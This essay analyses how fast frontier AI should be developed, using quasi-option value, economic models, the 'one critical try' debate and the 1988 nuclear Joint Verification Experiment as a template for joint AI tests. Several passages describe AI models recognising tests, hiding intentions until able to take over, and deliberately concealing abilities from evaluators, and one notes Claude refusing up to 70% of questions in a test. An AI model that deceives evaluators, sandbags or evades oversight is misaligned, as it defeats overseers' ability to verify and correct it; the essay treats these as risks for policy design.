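In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out how irreversibility should affect a decision when more information may arrive later. The extra value of keeping a choice open until then is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

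Suppose a technology will bring a gain of 10 with probability 0.8 and a loss of 30 with probability 0.2, and nobody can withdraw it once it exists. Building it now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 on average. The builder could instead wait a year, but values a result next year at 90% of the same result now. If the builder can learn whether the technology is good just by waiting, they will build it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10, or 7.2. If they can learn this only by building it, they will know no more next year than today, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 2, or 1.8.

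The quasi-option value is 5.4, the difference between the two values of waiting, with and without the information to come. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) explains it as a tax on building that would correct the mistake of someone who ignores that information. Such a person values building at 2 and waiting at 1.8, and so builds now. A tax of 5.4 would reduce the value of building to −3.4, so the person would wait.

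A positive quasi-option value doesn't always make waiting the better choice. If the bad outcome were a loss of 2 instead of 30, building now would be worth 7.6 and waiting to learn the truth would still be worth 7.2, so the builder should go ahead even though the quasi-option value is 0.36. Fisher and Hanemann wrote partly to correct another economist who had confused a positive quasi-option value with waiting being the better choice.

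If building is the only way to get information, the case for building is stronger. Fisher and Hanemann accepted this but thought such cases were less common than they might seem. An oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. But biologists can study whether a forest's plants have medical uses without anyone clearing the forest. AI may be similar, in that a company often has to release a product to learn what it is worth to customers but can study many of its dangers beforehand.

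### Trials that can be stopped

The builder could also run a one-year trial at a tenth of full scale, with a tenth of the gain or loss. If the trial reveals the truth, it is worth 7.4, with 0.2 from its own results and 7.2 from the better decision next year. That is slightly more than waiting is worth, even if waiting would also reveal the truth.

The trial is so valuable because it is both informative and reversible. The table shows what happens when either condition fails:

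| Choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 2.0 |
| Wait, if time reveals the truth | 7.2 |
| Wait, if only building reveals it | 1.8 |
| Trial that reveals the truth and can be withdrawn | 7.4 |
| Trial that reveals nothing about full scale | 2.0 |
| Trial that stays in place and does its harm a second time | 6.9 |
| Trial that spreads to full scale by itself | 2.0 |

A trial that cannot be undone but does not spread is worse than waiting if we would have learned the truth anyway, but it is still much better than building at full scale now. If it spreads by itself, as published model weights might, it is no better than building at full scale.

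Most trials are only partly informative. If the trial never raises a false alarm but detects a bad technology only some of the time, its value is 2 plus 5.4 times the chance of detection. A trial that catches half of all bad technologies is therefore worth 4.7, and it would have to catch more than 96% of them to be better than waiting for the truth to emerge over time.

### Learning with and without use

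Economists who have studied how fast to adopt AI disagree largely because they make different assumptions about where the information comes from. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, favour gradual adoption. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors already using the new technology can't switch back.

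Society learns by waiting, since every year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a disaster at a rate of 10% a year. If no disaster occurs, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8% after 10 years and about 3% after 20. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should adopt the technology first.

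The 2023 version of Acemoglu and Lensman's paper gives a formula for which sectors should adopt a new technology at any given time. Suppose the new technology is already twice as productive as the old one and improves by 3% a year, while the old one improves by 2%. Suppose also that each sector using the new technology has a 50% chance of being unable to abandon it after a disaster, and that society discounts the future at 5% a year. A sector should then switch immediately if a disaster would do annual damage of less than 1.67 times what the sector produces with the new technology.

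If the new technology improves by 4% a year instead, the limit falls to 1.33, so fewer sectors should switch. The limit falls because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage when people misuse it, and because a short delay matters less when the benefits will keep growing for a long time.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume, mainly for simplicity, that society discovers the danger equally fast whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that regulators can discover harm only if people use AI, and that wider use makes discovery more likely.

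His model covers two periods. Suppose that in each one, full adoption brings a gain of 10 if AI is harmless and a net loss of 30 if it isn't. Half as much adoption brings half the gain or loss, and reveals any harm half the time. With next year's results again worth 90% of this year's, the best level of adoption in the first period is:

| Chance that AI is harmful | If nobody can learn | If people learn by using AI and can withdraw it | If they learn by using AI but can't withdraw it |
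|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 26% | None | 100% | 47% |
| 40% | None | None | None |

These figures come from the payoffs in the model, because two of the formulas printed in the 2024 draft contain algebra errors.

If the chance of harm is 20%, AI is worth adopting on average, but the prospect of learning more is a reason to be more cautious about adopting it irreversibly. If the chance is 26%, adoption would lose money on average, but it is worth trying AI on a limited scale to find out whether it is harmful. Learning by doing can therefore justify either slower or faster adoption, depending on how optimistic society was initially.

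Gans is mainly thinking of harms such as misinformation and lost jobs, which grow with adoption and which regulators can still respond to. His model is a poor guide to a disaster that a single use could cause.

### When one action can be disastrous

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) studies an AI agent that faces this problem. In each new situation, the agent can act or do nothing. Doing nothing is always safe but teaches it nothing, while acting can bring a limited gain or an unlimited loss. The agent knows only that acting is beneficial in a familiar situation and that similar situations have similar results.

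If acting is worth 1 in the familiar situation, and each step away from it can reduce this value by at most 1, an agent risks losing 1 when it is two steps away and 99 when it is a hundred steps away. Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always acts first and learns afterwards can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They propose acting only fairly close to what is familiar and stopping wherever the results have been bad.

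Liaw and Plaut prove that no strategy, however cautious, can guarantee good results if every situation is far from anything familiar. An agent that never acts may miss large gains, but acting even once may bring an enormous loss. Like their cautious agent, an AI developer that expands in small steps relies on new situations resembling familiar ones. The developer assumes that a slightly more capable model will behave much like the last one.

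### A speed limit that adapts to evidence

A regulator usually knows less about a technology than the company building it. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule that protects society whatever the company knows. In their model, the company can raise the level of its technology but never lower it. The company has at least as much evidence as the regulator and cares more about the gains, or less about the harms, than society does.

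Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps the level of the technology at each date and changes as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only the evidence it can see. The company may go slower without penalty but can't go faster. They prove that no other rule, including any tax, gives society a better worst-case outcome.

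If a company has no extra evidence, no rule can do better than the regulator's own plan, so no rule can guarantee a better result than that plan. A company with more evidence might keep up with the limit, as the regulator planned, or it might hold back. Suppose the company would gain 10 if the technology is good and lose 5 if it is bad, while society would gain 10 or lose 30. The company would want to continue until the chance of harm reached two in three, but society would want to stop at one in four. If the company stops voluntarily, it must have seen evidence that would have persuaded society to stop much earlier.

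Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. This makes it harder for a company to go fast or stall in the hope of getting a better rule.

The guarantee applies only to the worst case. A company that has good private evidence of safety must still wait for the regulator to see enough evidence, and society loses the benefits in the meantime. The model also includes only one company, so it leaves out rivals who won't slow down unless everyone does. The regulator must also be able to measure how advanced the technology is, which is hard if the company keeps its best AI systems internal.

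### When to pause and do safety research

Slowing down also gives researchers time to make a technology safer. How much time they need depends on how productive their research is, which nobody has measured. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) asks whether a regulator could still promise to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay development by no more than a year.

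The numbers come from judgements by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. At full speed, AI would take 18 months to get from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Other forecasters have given much lower figures. Gan sets a limit of about 5% risk a month. Without any safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times.

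If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, each halving takes at least 2.9 months, even with all the developer's computing power. Six halvings fit into the 30 months available. If the research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, they wouldn't fit, and no policy would allow both promises to be kept.

The developer could come close to this limit by spending the first year entirely on safety research and then developing AI at the original pace. Since its computing power quadruples in a year, it could repeat the original development with an eighth of that power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The developer would keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed, and at that level the chance of catastrophe would fall to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value they would have got from AI over five years.

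In Gan's model, pausing early does more good than pausing late, even though a later pause would let researchers study more capable models. A month's pause is worthwhile if the safety research it allows removes more future danger than the current model causes during that month. Early on, the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead, so a pause does a lot of good. By month 16 of the 18, running the existing model has become so dangerous that a pause with the usual amount of safety research would do more harm than good.

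The best time for a year's pause therefore depends on how research changes as AI improves:

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2 | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 27% |

Pausing at month 9 instead of at the start helps only if later research is more productive and much of the early knowledge becomes obsolete. Even then, it lowers the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points. Losing early knowledge matters much more than the timing, since it roughly doubles the remaining danger. But these results depend on guesses in the scenario and on the assumption that even the half of the knowledge that becomes obsolete does so gradually.

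### One critical try

In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that lessons from weaker systems may fail all at once. They divide AI development into a period before AI could kill everyone or resist correction, and a period after. Researchers can safely test their methods only in the earlier period, but the methods have to work in the later one, when a failure would leave nobody able to try again.

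*A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forum discussion, reproduces an example from the book's online notes. Suppose you are considering making your colleague Bob dictator of your country, and you test him by making him pretend dictator of a town. He may behave well because the townspeople are watching and can remove him, which shows little about what he would do with an army. Researchers could instead try to read an AI's internal states, or make it believe it could seize power, but they would be relying on an untested theory of how its mind works.

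*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026) argues that gradual progress and good engineering don't remove this problem. It gives the example of Viking 1, a spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. NASA had designed it to accept software updates from Earth, so that engineers could correct mistakes after launch. In 1982 they sent an update to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and they never regained contact. Remote updates had helped for years, but engineers couldn't use them to fix a mistake that stopped the spacecraft from receiving them.

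The dispute is about whether researchers will learn enough from weaker systems, though people often take the argument to mean that they can learn nothing. Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, complained that Yudkowsky often blurred the two claims. Yudkowsky's 2026 essay makes the narrower one, that researchers can learn from weaker systems but may not learn enough. Engineers learned a great deal from earlier spacecraft and still lost the Mars Observer in 1993, probably because fuel vapour had built up during 11 months in space, in conditions they hadn't fully reproduced on Earth.

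The comments on *Irretrievability* define a critical try as an attempt that is itself likely to prevent further attempts. Deflecting an asteroid heading for Earth isn't necessarily a critical try, because engineers can learn from a failed mission if there is time to send several. A shield close to Earth would be a critical try, because they could test it only when the asteroid arrived.

### The gradualist reply

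An alignment researcher discussing the book objects that there would be many generations of AI, each a little more capable than the last and doing more important work, like somebody who becomes mayor of a town and then governor of a province. If AI systems tended to deceive people and pursue their own goals, this would show in growing failures along the way, unless they hid their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. The researcher can imagine people ignoring the warnings, but this would mean that humanity had "many shots and missed them all".

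This reply makes a disaster without any warning look less likely. Suppose five generations of models have a dangerous tendency, and each has a 50% chance of revealing it clearly. If these chances are independent, the tendency stays hidden through all five only about 3% of the time.

But the results from the five generations may not be independent. AI models can often recognise tests, and a model that understands its situation might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. If all five generations hide their intentions for the same reason, the chance that none reveals them could be close to 50%. The researcher thinks models are unlikely to wait like this, because a model would have to care almost entirely about taking over and be willing to leave the attempt to a later model.

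Developers also can't tell from warnings whether their repairs worked. In the same discussion, another participant points out that developers can fix every deception they detect and improve their monitoring each time, but they can't fully test the result until an AI really could take over. A developer that trains a model to stop failing a test may have made it honest or taught it to hide its intentions better, and the two might look the same until the model has a real opportunity to take over.

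The gradualists are probably right that researchers will see failures before any decisive moment. But Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger argument about what happens next, because successful repairs are convincing only if the same methods keep working when an AI has much more to gain by deceiving people. How much carries over is a matter of degree, as in Gan's model. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* doesn't settle how much, and a review in Lawfare lists three questions the book leaves open, including what will happen before the first superhuman system.

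### Why survival is weak evidence

Developers have released many generations of AI without a catastrophe, but that record doesn't prove the next release will be safe. If each release has an independent probability *p* of causing a disaster, the chance of *n* releases without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest risk that a clean record doesn't rule out with 95% confidence. The result is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

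After 100 safe releases, the risk per release could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. After ten, it could be as high as 26%, which would be unacceptable for a passenger aircraft. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 safe releases, far more than developers will ever make of frontier models.

It is usually a mistake to count conversations instead of releases, even though this makes the sample much larger. A billion conversations with one model are good evidence about how often it insults its users, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it would seize power if it could, because none of them gave it the chance.

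The rule also requires the next release to be like the previous ones. If the danger instead doubles with each generation, the next generation is about as dangerous as all the earlier ones put together, so a clean record of any length can't rule out a 95% chance of disaster next time. And if a disaster would leave no survivors, anyone who looks back will find a clean record, however great the risk was.

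People can learn more from studying how a disaster might happen than from a record of safe operation. Soviet reactors of the type used at Chernobyl ran for years before one exploded in 1986. According to a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, at least two people had already calculated, in secret reports, how such a reactor could explode under those same conditions. The authorities considered the repair too expensive for such a small risk. They told operators to avoid the dangerous conditions instead, but the control room did not display the figure operators needed to recognize them.

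## Experiments that rivals run together

In the earlier five-round race, the rivals lost 12 points before they had learned enough to settle, when a single programme might have produced the same evidence for three. A joint experiment, which rivals design, run or observe together, could be that programme. To replace racing as a source of evidence, it has to supply:

- a question whose answer both sides agree would change what they do
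- a design that neither side can rig
- results that both sides see at the same time
- terms, fixed in advance, for each possible result

If one side sees the results first, that private information alone can start a race. If the sides wait until after the results to agree on terms, whoever likes the result will want to use it as leverage, and the other will dispute what it means.

### An agreement that depends on the result

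Suppose that by pausing, two developers would each lose 10 points of business but avoid 20 points of damage if takeoff is fast. One developer thinks a fast takeoff is 10% likely and refuses to pause now, because it would give up 10 points of business to avoid an average of two points of damage. The other thinks a fast takeoff is 90% likely and wants to pause at once.

The sceptic and the worried developer would both accept a pause that begins only if a reliable test shows that takeoff will be fast. The sceptic expects to gain one point on average, and the worried developer nine. Their disagreement ruled out any fixed split of the gains in the earlier example, but it doesn't prevent a deal here because each expects the test to confirm its view.

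Real tests are less reliable. Suppose both developers agree to stop using new models for AI research for 90 days if an evaluator finds that either is progressing at more than 2.5 times an agreed earlier pace. METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. With errors of that size, a developer whose true pace was 2 times the earlier one would wrongly trigger the pause about 8% of the time, and one whose true pace was 3 times would avoid it about 13% of the time. Averaging two independent measurements would reduce these figures to about 2% and 5%. But if both evaluators used the same test questions, they would share some errors, which averaging wouldn't remove.

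The choice of method can matter more than random error. When METR included models from every developer, its estimate fell to 1.4, so a pause with a threshold of 1.5 would have begun under one calculation but not the other. The rivals therefore have to agree on the test questions, the models, the earlier period and the formula before anyone knows the result.

They also need to verify that the evaluator is testing each developer's best models, including unreleased ones, and that developers stop their research during a pause. From outside, chips running a forbidden experiment look much like chips serving customers. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies regularly disclose how they divide their computing power and that an independent auditor check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make its models more capable.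 Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping that share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they consider too short to make AI safe but long enough to negotiate something more durable.

A pause clause also changes what a developer wants the test to show. When the rivals were only dividing the gains from AI, the leader could get 30 more points by making takeoff look fast. If a fast result also triggers a pause that costs the leader money, it has less reason to exaggerate and may even want takeoff to look slow. An agreement that both divides the gains and includes a pause clause could partly balance these incentives, though nobody could set the amounts exactly.

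### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union measured two nuclear explosions together to settle an argument about how to measure them. In 1974 they had signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both said they were observing the limit, but neither had ratified the treaty, and American officials doubted they could tell whether Soviet tests complied.

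Seismologists estimate the size of a distant explosion from how strongly it shakes the ground. American scientists had worked out the relationship mainly from their tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The older, colder rock beneath the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, carries the waves better, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal. If the magnitude rises by 0.8 for every tenfold increase in yield, and the Soviet rock adds 0.35, a legal explosion of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 410 kilotons.

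Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed false accusations of Soviet cheating on a failure to allow for these differences. In *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found the estimated yields consistent with Soviet compliance.

The Reagan administration wanted a more direct method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower a cable into a hole close to the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushes the cable, and instruments record how quickly the intact part gets shorter. A bigger explosion crushes the cable faster. The Soviets preferred seismology, which they could do without letting foreigners into their test site.

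Specialists from American and Soviet weapons laboratories met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* recounts that the two sides decided to try the rival methods on the same two explosions, one in each country. Secretary of State George Shultz and Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed the agreement in 1988.

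The first explosion took place in Nevada on 17 August and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Each was supposed to be between 100 and 150 kilotons. Scientists from both countries put their own cables near each bomb, and both countries recorded the explosions at their seismic stations. They exchanged the measurements, along with data on five earlier tests at each site. The host could use equipment that stopped the visitors' cables from picking up signals about the bomb's design but still let them measure its power.

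Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, used curves that seismologists had drawn up beforehand to estimate the Soviet explosion at 113 kilotons from its seismic waves, close to the results from the cables. One explosion can't show how large the errors usually are, but seismologists could use this test of known size at Semipalatinsk to correct their estimates of other tests.

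The experiment worked partly because it tested the instruments. Even if the host had set off a smaller bomb than promised, the scientists could still have seen whether two ways of measuring the explosion agreed.

In June 1990 the two governments signed new verification rules, which included seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, and the treaty took effect on 11 December. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the joint experiment with leading to ratification. But van der Vink and Paine, who reviewed the negotiations of 1982 to 1990, argue that opponents of a test ban had exaggerated the uncertainty of seismic methods and then called it a fatal flaw. If they are right, the experiment removed the opponents' excuse as much as it reduced real doubt about the methods, and it could do so only because both governments had come to want an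 agreement.

Scientists outside government had already shown that such cooperation was possible. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismic stations near Soviet and American nuclear test sites. American seismologists installed the first one near Semipalatinsk that July, during a Soviet pause in testing. When Soviet tests resumed in 1987, the Americans had to switch off their equipment during the explosions.

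The scientists could still set off chemical explosives to study how waves travelled through the rock. One of these experiments used 10 tons of TNT under the Black Rock Desert in Nevada in April 1988, according to the Black Rock Desert Wiki's *1988 Nuclear Verification Experiment*. The stations produced useful data and made it harder to claim that the Soviet government would never let Americans near a test site, though they couldn't verify a treaty.

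### Joint tests of AI

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, founded in 2024, links government bodies from ten members, which include the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union but not China. In the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same tests to Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They found that small differences in how they ran a test could change the score.

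The second exercise tested two downloadable models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of an AI grader both varied between languages. A third exercise tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. It too was mainly about how to run the tests.

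Most of these tests were hard to rig because they used downloadable models, so every institute could run an identical copy. But the institutes were not competing with each other, and no policy depended on the results. Like the 1988 experiment, the exercises compared instruments, but there was no dispute to make the comparison important.

In the summer of 2025, the rivals OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as its own Claude models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. In a test of whether models invent facts, OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made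 more mistakes.

Neither company could easily have submitted a weakened model, because customers were already using the real ones. But for the same reason, a determined customer could have found out most of what the exercise revealed. It did not cover unreleased models or the pace of research, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 before the findings appeared.

Evaluators working inside a company can study both. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, and considers them key to verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for its assessment of Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that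 by October six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

This arrangement addresses the question that matters most to rivals, but they see only what Anthropic leaves unredacted. Lorica notes that METR's access to internal systems and unreleased models was also restricted. An evaluator may also struggle with a developer that wants to deceive it. METR warned in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which relied on much less access, that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

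| Exercise | Question matters to both sides | Hard to rig | Both see the results at once | Terms fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| AI safety institutes, 2024–2025 | Partly | Mostly | Yes | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Yes | Partly | No | No |

Even the 1988 agreement didn't oblige either government to ratify the treaty if the measurements agreed. Two more years of talks did little harm because nuclear weapons were changing slowly by then. AI is changing faster, so its developers would need firmer terms.

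Rivals could copy the 1988 design more closely by testing their audit methods together. A neutral laboratory could train a small model to hide a particular ability, and evaluators chosen by each side could try to find it. If both groups nearly always succeeded, each side would have more reason to trust the other's audits. Neither side would know, however, whether the same methods could find an ability that a much more capable model had learned to hide without being deliberately trained to.

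### The pacing proposals of 2026

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use "pacing" in *How to pace the US frontier* to mean controlling when developers reach a given level of AI capability. The idea has many supporters. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by AI employees, now has 1,386 signatories. But supporters have agreed on few details, and in November Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knew what pacing would mean in practice.

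Amodei (2026) gave a more definite answer on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which calls for laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also proposes a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. It is also delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

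Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how long these measures would delay the full automation of AI research:

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | 2 to 3 days |

The first two estimates assume that the waiting period applies throughout takeoff, and all three are highly uncertain. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14-day offer as hopelessly inadequate. The offer is a very weak way to slow AI down, but it could be more useful for measurement, because evaluators would get two weeks to study a model before it began to change the pace of research.

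A fixed waiting period applies regardless of test results. Amodei would let an agency lengthen it, and he also favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved enough. That would make the pace depend on evidence, but Lifland thinks the current science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid disputed judgements, and he prefers limits on the computing power used for AI research. An auditor can check such a limit more easily than a claim that a model is safe, but the limit needs something like the result-dependent agreement above to loosen or tighten as people learn more.

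Congress has begun to consider such powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a draft SAFE AI Act that would let a government testing centre require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Meanwhile, the leading companies have signed a nonbinding accord with the White House. On 3 December they and the administration's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals, including hiring outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

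International plans are less advanced. The United States has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could warn each side of an accident but wouldn't test anything. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists its aims: human control of AI, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands. The government will seek this agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home, according to *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026).

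The compact is still a proposal. Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. The institute has also warned that there is no reliable proof that current safety methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The compact's four aims include independent checks, but nothing yet commits a country to act on the results. Still, the G20 includes China, so the compact could bring together governments that the existing network of institutes does not.

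### When a leader would share

A leader may object that a laggard gains most from a joint experiment, since the laggard learns things the leader already knows. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* models when a leader might share anyway. In the model, the laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that countries don't divert it to weapons.

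Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, such a deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too large nor too small. To illustrate one way this can happen, suppose the winner of a race gets 100 points and each side loses five by racing. If the laggard stays out, the leader is certain to get the 100 points. If the leader shares its other discoveries, it loses 20 points and the laggard gains 30.

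| Laggard's chance of winning a race | Laggard's gain from racing | Leader's loss if the laggard races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 15 | The leader would rather face a race than share |
| 25% | 20 | 30 | Both prefer the deal |
| 40% | 35 | 45 | The laggard would rather race |

If the leader stops sharing, the laggard can start racing again. In the middle row, this threat keeps the leader sharing, because it would lose more from a race than from sharing. The leader doesn't have to make a promise about the distant future that the laggard can't enforce. Stafford and Trager also show that neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly.

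If a joint experiment taught the laggard enough about the dangerous technology to raise its chance of winning from 25% to 40%, the laggard would then prefer to race. Leaders therefore have more reason to share methods for testing models, securing them or using them in medicine than methods for training them. Safety methods may be the best choice, because Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, though even very fast safety progress doesn't rule out racing in their model.

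### Secrets, weak models and full-scale runs

Rivals may also learn dangerous things from a joint test. The 1988 experiment suggests designing the test to reveal one agreed number and little else. An evaluator could report only whether a developer's pace had passed 2.5 times the earlier level. The rival could not then check the calculation, but each side could choose an evaluator, and the two could work in the same secure room. A rival that hears "yes" would still learn that a faster pace is possible.

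Cheating is a harder problem. A developer whose pace has tripled could avoid the pause by submitting a model that makes it look as if the pace has only doubled. Evaluators with employee-like access can compare the submitted model with the ones staff use every day. To fool them, the developer would have to keep its best model from most of its own researchers and lose much of the advantage of having it. A small team could still use the model in secret, and a capable model might hold back its abilities without anyone telling it to. Hidden-ability exercises could help measure how often evaluators miss concealed abilities.

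Some proposals avoid the need to measure capability by limiting what developers build. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, for instance, want the United States and China to lead a group of countries that would limit the size of training runs and restrict the most dangerous kinds of research. Verification is central to their plan because the two countries don't trust each other. Such an agreement would deliberately leave some questions about larger systems unanswered.

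If a question can only be answered by building a full-scale system, a joint experiment still carries the dangers of building one, but it can spare rivals from each doing their own run. If each run has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, two separate runs carry a total risk of almost 10%, while a single shared run carries 5%. Rivals that share a run also have less reason to hurry.

The rivals would have to decide beforehand who could use the model afterwards. They might keep it in a facility where it runs only with both sides' permission, or agree to delete it once they have their answer, but the researchers would still remember how they trained it. A joint run therefore reduces the danger only if the rivals would otherwise have built the system separately. If both are willing to leave the question unanswered, agreeing not to build the system would be safer.
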